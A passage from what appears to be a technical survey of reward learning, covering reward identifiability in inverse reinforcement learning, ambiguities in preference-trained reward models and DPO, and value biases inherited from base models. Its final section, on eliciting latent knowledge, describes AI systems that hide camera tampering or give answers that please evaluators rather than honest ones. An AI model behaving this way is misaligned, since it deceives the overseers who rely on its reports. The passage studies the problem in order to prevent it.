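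| Reward for A | Reward for B | Average in training | Average in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| −125 | 135 | 5 | −99 |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Take any true reward, any two sets of dynamics τ₁ and τ₂, and any target value for each state and action. Some S′-redistribution under τ₁ gives a reward whose average under τ₂ equals the target wherever the two dynamics differ. The proof solves two linear equations, one that preserves the average reward under τ₁ and one that sets the average under τ₂ to the target. A solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. If the dynamics differ for every state and action, the learned reward could therefore make any policy optimal under τ₂. The result covers any data computed from a Q-function, including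 optimal and Boltzmann-rational behaviour.

The theorem shows that bad rewards fit the data, but it doesn't show that a learner will choose one. Like the two-feature model at the start, a learner that begins with both rewards at 0 and fits their average by gradient descent ends with both at 5. Because it gives A and B the same reward, its average in the new environment is 5 instead of 9. If the probability of A rose only from 0.5 to 0.51, lowering the new average to −99 would require rewards of about −5,195 and 5,205, so limiting the size of the rewards would also limit the damage from small changes in that probability.

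The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution cannot change it, but potential shaping can still change which actions are best when the environment changes. Suppose the robot's workshop closes, and trying to go there now ends the task. Under the original reward, that action earns 0, and delivering directly is better by 4. Under the shaped reward, it earns 2, as in training, and the two actions are equally good. The shaping term was correct only when the action led to the workshop.

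### Learning from several environments

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit a single policy. They assume an agent that maximises its return plus λ times the entropy of its choices, so that it keeps some randomness in its behaviour. Given its policy π, every compatible reward has the form

R(s, a) = λ·log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·(average of v over the next state),

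where v can be any function of the state. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown values, but the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. The n remaining unknowns are the values of v, which represents how much the agent expects to gain from each state onwards. Behaviour alone does not reveal how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to.

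Recent work extends this result, but the ambiguity remains. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version for general states and actions, including continuous ones. In this version, rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping and changes that the agent's trajectories almost never encounter. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) connects the problem to economic models of sequential choice, where researchers resolve it by adding a normalisation.

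Observing the same preferences under different conditions can also separate immediate from future reward. If the robot's discount rate falls to 0.2, the original reward gives returns of 4 for the direct route and 2 for the workshop, while the shaped reward from the table gives 2 and 2.4. A Boltzmann-rational robot with β = 1 would then visit the workshop about 12 per cent of the time under the original reward and 60 per cent under the shaped one. Observing the robot at both discount rates therefore separates two rewards that looked identical at the original rate.

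Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to an added constant if the agents have different discount rates or sufficiently different dynamics. They contrast this with earlier work by Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh, who showed that observing a demonstrator in several suitably chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant and a scale.

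A deadline can have a similar effect within one environment. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied agents with a fixed number of steps and a reward that does not change over time, in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended their result to random environments. As the deadline approaches, the agent has less future to consider, and the resulting change in its behaviour helps to reveal the immediate rewards. With one step left and nothing to gain afterwards, the robot would go to the workshop about 2 per cent of the time under the original reward and half the time under the shaped one. In a deterministic environment, behaviour is enough to identify the rewards if the agent can stay in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps, and the deadline is at least d + 1 steps away.

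### A test for whether the environments differ enough

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition for two experts into a calculation. Each expert's policy gives the formula above with a different unknown v. The experts share a reward, so the two expressions must be equal for every state and action. This gives a system of linear equations with two unknowns for each of the n states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant undetermined.

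In 100 randomly generated environments with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for a 100-state grid in which moves went astray at two different rates. In real applications, the dynamics must be estimated from data, and small errors can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also give a stricter test that allows for a known level of error.

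Some environments fail the test no matter how many experts one observes. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent cannot affect. Adding a bonus for sunny days raises every policy's return equally, so it never changes behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified whenever the state contains an exogenous variable, one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state.

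A learned reward can still work in other environments when the true reward cannot be identified. This depends on whether every reward that fits the observed experts is also good enough in the new environment, and Rolland and colleagues give a second rank condition for this. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for other wind patterns, although the reward remained unidentifiable and further experts added no information.

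Restricting the possible rewards can also remove ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 required to identify the reward. The true reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, all known quantities. When Rolland and colleagues limited the search to such sums, they could identify all three weights exactly. This depends on listing the right quantities, since a person who cared about something else would not fit the model.

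### A rational agent and its mirror image

All these methods assume that we know how people turn their preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns rewards into policies. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy p(R).

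For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that does what p would do with the reward reversed:

(−p)(R) = p(−R).

Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a rational person who wants R and an anti-rational person who wants −R behave identically. Someone who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose well, or prefer coffee and choose badly every time. Changing the environment does not distinguish the two planners, because they behave alike there too. Noisy choices cannot distinguish them either unless one assumes that β is positive, because reversing the signs of both β and the returns in the comparison formula leaves every probability unchanged.

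Without any restriction on the planner, every reward fits every policy, because for any policy, some planner ignores its reward and always produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant could make serious mistakes. Whatever it does, its regret (the return lost by not acting optimally) would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the person's behaviour.

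Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Reversing both the planner p and the reward R takes only a few extra instructions, so (p, R) and (−p, −R) have similar complexity. Other unwanted pairs are close to the simplest that fit the behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards, and another combines a reward for doing exactly what the person does with a planner that maximises immediate reward.

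They also argue that the intended explanation of human behaviour is probably more complex than these, because it would have to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay and which of their choices count as mistakes. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The evidence for it is that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method and that people's judgements about what is rational vary.

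### Replies to the argument

The conjecture is open to challenge because the intended explanation can be complex without being more complex than the alternatives, which must also describe the person's behaviour. If people's behaviour comes from something like a planner applied to a reward, the shortest way to describe the behaviour might be to describe those two parts. The unwanted pairs would then be slightly longer, since they would have to include that description and add something to it.

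A related objection is that the argument would also undermine physics. A law that lists every event, starting from an empty universe, could explain everything that happens, but scientists still rely on simplicity to choose better theories. One answer is that physicists can test a theory by its predictions, including those about new experiments, whereas (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour in every experiment.

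Neither objection removes the sign symmetry. If shorter programs were much more probable, a few extra instructions might count against (−p, −R), but which version is shorter depends on the programming language. An engineer may describe the same machine as maximising a reward or minimising a penalty, and neither description is clearly simpler. Treating the number as something the person wants rather than wants to avoid is an additional assumption.

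People's statements about themselves are also evidence of their preferences. Someone who says "I should have exercised instead of watching television" appears to identify a mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, and to infer preferences from such statements, an observer must assume that they are usually sincere and well informed. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about each other's preferences, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions. Even a weak one, such as that people choose what they want more often than what they don't, would rule out the complete reversal. It is harder to find assumptions that also separate ordinary mistakes from unusual preferences.

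### How wrong the model of behaviour can be

A designer who assumes a particular planner will usually be at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors are harmless. If the designer assumes Boltzmann rationality, the learned reward still has the right optimal policies as long as people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. If the designer assumes that people always act optimally, no error is harmless.

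A trained system may not reach an optimal policy, so designers may also want the learned reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling. Under this stricter standard, a reward learned with the Boltzmann-rational model is still guaranteed to be correct if the model's value of β is wrong, but not if the model has any other error.

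A learner that assumes the wrong discount rate or dynamics is not guaranteed to meet either standard. For example, the robot's two rewards are equivalent at γ = 0.5, but at γ = 0.2 the best route is direct under one and through the workshop under the other. With the wrong discount rate, a learner therefore treats some rewards as interchangeable when they are not. These results cover only whether the optimal policies or ranking are exactly right, so they do not show how much harm a small error causes.

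Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences due to potential shaping, S′-redistribution and scale. This distance is 0 exactly when the rewards rank all policies alike. Subtracting one reward from the other without this step would be misleading, since R and 100R rank all policies alike but have very different values, while 0.001R and −0.001R are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders. Using their measure, Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

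## What preference data leave open in reward models for text

Developers of language models often learn a reward by asking people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a numerical score, to predict which answer people prefer. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which applies the previous section's formula for noisy comparisons to a prompt x and two answers y1 and y2:

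P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

As before, a response is chosen 73 per cent of the time over one whose reward is 1 lower. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

### A free constant for every prompt

Let c(x) be any function of the prompt. Adding it to the reward of every answer leaves the difference unchanged:

[r(x, y1) + c(x)] − [r(x, y2) + c(x)] = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2).

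The choice probabilities and the loss therefore stay the same too. This is potential shaping in a task with a single step. The same limit applies to the network's weights. The score is usually a weighted sum of features computed from the prompt and the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparisons identify only the weight directions that affect reward differences.

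Developers next train the language model to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, usually the model they started with. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities π have moved from the reference probabilities π_ref. The best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding c(x) multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, exp(c(x)/β), so the policy does not change. For instance, suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and β = 1. Rewards of 2 and 1 lead to probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and so do rewards of 12 and 11.

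The constant c(x) matters when someone compares scores across prompts. A score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another does not show that the first answer is better, so a developer who keeps only answers above a fixed score is partly selecting by c(x).

It also matters when developers combine reward models. To be cautious, some take the lowest score any model gives. In this example, adding 5 to both of model 2's scores reverses the result, although model 2's preference stays the same.

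| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 1 | A |
| Model 2 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 1 | B |
| Model 2 with 5 added | 5 | 6 | B |
| Lower of the two, after the addition | 3 | 1 | A |

Averaging avoids this problem, since A leads by 0.5 either way. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out that medians and minimums of such scores are meaningless. They remove the ambiguity by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero.

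### Answers that nobody compares

A more serious ambiguity arises when the answers to one prompt fall into groups that annotators never compare with each other. Suppose A and B are formal answers, C and D are informal, and annotators only compare answers in the same style. They prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time and C to D 88 per cent of the time. The data then imply that A's reward is 1 higher than B's and C's is 2 higher than D's, but adding any number k to the rewards of both C and D fits the data equally well. The table shows the best policy for two values of k, with β = 1 and a reference model that gives all four answers equal probability.

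| Answer | Reward (k = 0) | Probability | Reward (k = −3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (formal) | 1 | 22% | 1 | 66% |
| B (formal) | 0 | 8% | 0 | 24% |
| C (informal) | 2 | 61% | −1 | 9% |
| D (informal) | 0 | 8% | −3 | 1% |

Unlike c(x), k changes what the language model does. Comparing A with C often enough to estimate the probability that A is chosen would determine k and therefore every remaining difference.

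In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that if a Bradley-Terry model can represent people's preferences, the best fit recovers the choice probabilities for the pairs compared in the data. The guarantee does not cover other pairs. If no Bradley-Terry model fits, training finds the closest one, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

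A neural network still scores every answer, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Training on other prompts may therefore determine k, but its value depends on how the network generalises.

### Equivalence classes in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same choice probabilities and the same best policy, so learning any one of them is enough.

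Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two answers. DPO therefore replaces the reward with the first term and minimises

−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))),

where y_w is the answer that the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one.

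Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every equivalence class contains a reward of this form. Each class contains only one, because the probabilities must sum to 1. In the earlier example with two answers, the rewards (2, 1) and (12, 11) both become about (0.38, −0.62).

This removes the ambiguity in c(x) but not the one in k. The DPO loss depends only on how the two answers in a training pair compare, so both policies in the table above have the same loss. How much probability each style receives then depends on how the language model generalises. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a related theorem that, to guarantee the best policy, methods such as DPO need data that cover the answers of every possible policy, whereas reinforcement learning that generates new answers needs coverage only for the best policy.

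Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO matches reward-based training only under a further condition. For every training pair, they require

log(π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) > −(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) / β.

This fails if the reference model favours the rejected answer too strongly. Suppose it gives the preferred answer a probability of 10 per cent and the rejected one 90 per cent, with a reward difference of 1 and β = 1. The log ratio of these probabilities is −2.2. Reward-based training adds 1 to it, which leaves it negative and raises the preferred answer's probability only to 23 per cent. Yang and colleagues say that the methods then have different objectives, because DPO rewards improvement over the reference model even if the model still favours the rejected answer.

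However, the terms in Rafailov and colleagues' derivation cancel for any reference model that gives both answers some probability. With unlimited data from a Bradley-Terry model, DPO's loss in this example is also lowest at 23 per cent. The condition therefore describes when either method leaves the model favouring the answer that people reject, but does not by itself distinguish the two methods' ideal solutions. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients weaken as the model improves on its reference. This could stop training early, but it does not change which policy is best. Their remedy adds a constraint that favours the preferred answer outright.

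### When annotators disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that all annotators share one reward. If their rewards differ and the data do not record who made each choice, different populations can produce the same data. Suppose 60 per cent of choices favour answer A over answer B. Everyone might choose A 60 per cent of the time, or half of the annotators might choose it 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's average lead in reward is 0.41 in the first population and 0.67 in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in a broad class can recover how much reward differences vary between people.

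*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. In its example, a chatbot advises students about college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and the rest each gain 20, for an average gain of 3.2. If the rest each gained only 1, the average would be a loss of 0.6. In both cases, if users choose without error, 80 per cent of choices favour the answer that leaves the information out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always rank answers by their average benefit.

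They also prove that a Bradley-Terry model instead ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the others, if annotators compare all pairs equally often. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | n/a | 60% | 60% | 60% |
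| B | 40% | n/a | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | n/a | 20% |

The reward model scores B highest, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. Without C, it would score A highest. The order of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developers include. But the Borda count agrees with the average benefit if the hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to every answer.

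Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a data set in which annotators judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training data and method | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
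| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is a value near the bottom of the distribution of scores that a model predicts for each answer, so it penalises answers on which the two kinds of judgement conflict. Using the distribution's average instead gave 32.1 per cent, so the improvement came from using the low value. The 25.1 per cent figure fits the Borda-count theorem but is not a strong test of it, because many ways of mixing the two objectives would give an intermediate result.

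### Rankings of three answers

Pairwise comparisons can also hide which preferences are held by the same person. Suppose that in one population all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common, while in another half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish the populations. If people instead choose the best of all three, B wins a third of the time in the first population and never in the second.

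In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove that when people's rewards for three or more answers follow a joint Gaussian distribution, infinitely many sets of means and correlations give the same pairwise choices. They also prove that choices of the best of three answers identify the means and correlations, apart from a common shift and scale that no choice could reveal. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Chidambaram and colleagues similarly argue that DPO needs richer feedback than pairwise comparisons when groups of annotators differ.

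The Gaussian assumption is important here because, without further assumptions, rankings of three answers at a time cannot tell all populations apart. Four answers have 24 possible rankings, so describing a population fully takes 23 independent proportions. Rankings of three give at most 20, five for each of the four triples.

Recording who made each choice can also help. In the population with two types, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while in the population with six types, only a third of those who prefer A to B do. But a 50–50 split does not necessarily mean that people differ. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and how much comes from forcing them to choose when neither option is their real answer, as when they are indifferent.

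### Anchoring the scores

Some reward models predict how much people's scores for an answer vary, as well as the average score. In a Gaussian reward model, the score of an answer has mean r and standard deviation s, and the first answer wins with probability

Φ((r1 − r2) / √(s1² + s2²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that two changes leave this probability unaffected: adding a constant to every mean, and multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Since people compare answers to the same prompt, both numbers could even differ from prompt to prompt. A large s therefore does not by itself show that people disagree strongly.

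Their solution is to ask whether each answer's score exceeds two fixed thresholds, τ1 and τ2, which act as anchors. If z1 and z2 are the values at which Φ equals the two probabilities of exceeding them, then

s = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2) and r = τ1 + s · z1.

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84 per cent of people's scores for an answer exceed 0 and 50 per cent exceed 1, then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so s = 1 and r = 1. If only 69 per cent exceed 0 and 50 per cent still exceed 1, the mean r is still 1 but s is about 2.

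This method recovered both the mean and the variance in simulations, and it outperformed other reward models on four data sets with divided preferences. But Fang and colleagues took the anchor labels for those data sets from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. The learned scale therefore depends on those models, and s may partly reflect how they score responses rather than how much people disagree.

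### Values inherited from the base model

Even when annotators agree, a single choice shows which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (*ResponseRank*, 2025) point out that ordinary reward models must infer this strength by generalising across comparisons. Their method also uses response times, since people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. In simulations, it matched ordinary training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data.

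How a reward model generalises may depend on its base model, the pretrained language model it is trained from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The reward models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half of which asked for the worst thing instead. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two dimensions of value, agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "family").

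On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed on negative prompts. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). These preferences are relative, since the Llama-based models still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words (an average of 3.67 and 2.33, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models).

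The base models showed the same difference before any reward training. Llama 3.2 3B ranked agency words higher by probability than Gemma 2 2B did, and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two models' log-probabilities as a reward, as DPO does. In all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, the shift from Gemma to Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love".

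The ten reward models differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork data set, and others on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from a separate data set, Unified Feedback.

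In the Skywork run, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings stabilised about a third of the way through training, with a gap remaining. Across the runs, the source of the data had little effect on the gap, but more data reduced it, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

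There were two exceptions. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the other two remained after about 100,000 comparisons. Llama- and Gemma-based models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve the base model's preferences.

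### Whether the base model fills the gap

The controlled runs used the same comparisons and procedure, so they are good evidence that the base model affects the learned reward. The free constant c(x) cannot explain the difference, because it does not change how a model ranks answers to one prompt. A more likely explanation is that the data contained few comparisons between one-word answers like these, so their rankings depended on what the models had learned before reward training.

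The gap between the models narrowed with more data, which would not be expected if the comparisons left the choice between agency and communion entirely open. This suggests that the data did favour some balance between the two, but too weakly to override the starting point quickly. More comparisons also meant more training, from about 1,600 steps with the smallest data set to 13,000 with the largest, but the extra steps alone are unlikely to explain the result, since the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing early. The training method may also have limited how far the models could move, because it updated only small matrices added to the network.

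Base models can differ because of chance in pretraining as well as the values in their training text. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 new answers, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. This supports the idea that comparisons leave much of a reward model's behavior undetermined, and shows that chance in pretraining can affect that behavior.

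The Llama–Gemma gap recurs across model sizes and versions, which makes chance a weaker explanation. But the two families differ in architecture, training data and tuning, and the experiments do not show which difference causes the gap. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that ten reward models with the same Gemma base and the same data differed by more than constant offsets. Christian and colleagues used fixed seeds, so their controlled runs do not show how much of the gap such variation could explain.

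Repeating the runs with several seeds would measure that variation. Adding direct comparisons between agency and communion words would test the role of the missing data. If a few of these comparisons closed the gap and the same number of ordinary ones did not, that would be strong evidence that the base model had determined what the original comparisons left open.

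## Honest answers and answers that satisfy the evaluator

Annotators judge an answer by what they can see. If a model has information they lack, it can give an answer they approve of even though its own information suggests the answer is wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond. A predictor uses recent camera footage and a planned series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system then chooses the actions whose predicted footage people like best. It may therefore choose a plan in which someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

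Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report such facts when asked. An obvious approach is to attach a second output, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator reads the answer from the predictor's internal computation and puts it in human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe. If every training label is correct, both give the same answers in training and so have the same loss. If people sometimes mislabel examples, the human simulator can get a lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes.

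### The weather reporter

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem. Its main example is an AI system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check an answer about the temperature against the measurements. Sunshine isn't measured, but it affects the measurements, so both the system and the developers can guess at it.

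Their definitions are as follows:

- A variable is observable to an agent if the agent has direct access to it when making a decision. Every other variable is latent for that agent. ELK concerns variables that are latent for the people asking the questions.
- An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it observes.
- An agent is a function that returns a policy for every possible change in the environment. It is robustly capable if that policy is always optimal.
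- A training strategy consists of an objective that depends only on what the developers observe, a way of collecting data under the available conditions, and a training algorithm.

Suppose 30 per cent of days are calm, and 90 per cent of calm days and 10 per cent of windy days are sunny. If wind is the only useful clue, the honest answer on a calm day is "sunny", which is false on one calm day in ten. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful answers are the same if the agent's observations determine the answer and the agent is capable enough. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that, in suitable environments, an agent that performs almost optimally under every change must have an almost correct causal model of its environment.

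Rewarding correct answers would encourage honesty even when the observations leave some doubt, because the most probable answer is right most often. But the developers cannot see the sunshine, so they can only reward answers that match their own best guess.

Suppose the wind gauge jams after training and reads "calm" every day. The system detects the fault but the developers don't. Since 34 per cent of days are sunny (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1), the system's best guess without a working gauge is "not sunny".

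| Situation | Honest answer | Answer the developers accept |
|---|---|---|
| Training, calm reading | Sunny | Sunny |
| Training, windy reading | Not sunny | Not sunny |
| Gauge jammed, calm reading | Not sunny | Sunny |

An evaluation simulator always gives the answer in the last column. In training, it is right 90 per cent of the time, the same as an honest agent. Once the gauge jams, it is right 34 per cent of the time, while the honest agent is right 66 per cent of the time.

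### The impossibility theorem

The theorem has four premises:

1. The objective rewards an answer exactly when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes under some other condition.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable under the training conditions. That is, for all the developers know, the algorithm may output any of them.

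It concludes that training may output the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

In the proof, the evaluator makes a mistake only if the most probable truth, given what the agent observes, differs from the evaluator's most probable verdict. When the developers accept "sunny" on a calm day that was cloudy, they are wrong about the weather but make no mistake in this sense, because the agent could not have learned from the report that the day was cloudy.

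To prove the theorem, Friedl and colleagues compare a goal that rewards the most probable answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. Both goals have the same optimal policies under every training condition (premise 2). An agent that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore robustly capable in training, so the algorithm may output it (premise 4). This agent gives a dishonest answer in at least one condition, such as the jammed gauge (premise 3).

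Exchanging the two goals is a symmetry in the sense that it leaves the training reward of every optimal policy unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine which goal the model learns, and adding more reports from stations with working gauges won't change that.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes in training. If the agent can predict the mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose some training reports came from stations with jammed gauges and the developers marked "sunny" as correct for all of them. An honest agent that knew about the faults would then earn less reward than one that copied the developers' error. Random labelling errors do not put honest agents at this disadvantage as long as the honest answer remains the one most likely to earn the reward. The companion theorem also requires that the agent's answers not affect the environment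 in ways that influence its reward, a condition the main theorem does not need.

### How much each premise contributes

The argument relies mostly on premise 4. The conclusion follows immediately once the evaluation simulator is known to be optimal in training and training may output any optimal agent. The proof does not establish the abstract's broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. An algorithm that uses only such feedback might still always produce the honest agent because of its starting weights or architecture, just as fixed starting weights determined the outcome in the two-feature model.

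The theorem also doesn't tell us how likely training is to produce an evaluation simulator. It would hold whether one training run in a million produced one or nearly all of them did. Its practical importance therefore depends on which of the two solutions the learner's inductive bias favours.

Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would favour the direct translator, and found a possible counterexample to each one.

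| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour honesty | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation could be more complex still if the predictor's concepts are far from human ones |
| Long computation | A translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached | Imitating human reasoning may be cheap on the training questions |
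| Using late stages of the predictor's computation | A human simulator needs the finished footage | A reporter could stop once the camera has been compromised, when it is already clear what people will believe |
| Inconsistent answers across inputs | A human simulator treats each input separately | A reporter could learn to tell a consistent false story |

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they found one plausible way it could fail. They thought some penalties, especially those on computation, gave honesty a real advantage.

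Penalties like these also fall outside premise 1 when they depend on the reporter's internal computation as well as its answers. Christiano and colleagues think using such information is probably necessary, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which analyse a network's internals, as a source of feedback. The theorem does not rule out either approach, but developers would still need a way to recognise an honest computation.

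Developers can also attack premise 3 by training under more conditions. If they compare reports with those from a second station, they can detect a jammed gauge and reward the honest answer. This separates the two goals for that fault, but leaves them tied wherever the developers could still be wrong without knowing it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a way to use pairs of situations that look identical to people. In one, the diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator uses only the footage, so it must give the same answer in both, and developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. A reporter whose answers differ may still not be honest, though, since it could be responding to some irrelevant difference between the two situations.

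Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables. A real model might have no internal variable that corresponds to "sunny", and then it would be hard even to define an honest answer. The assumption makes the developers' task easier, so dropping it would not remove the difficulty the theorem describes.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

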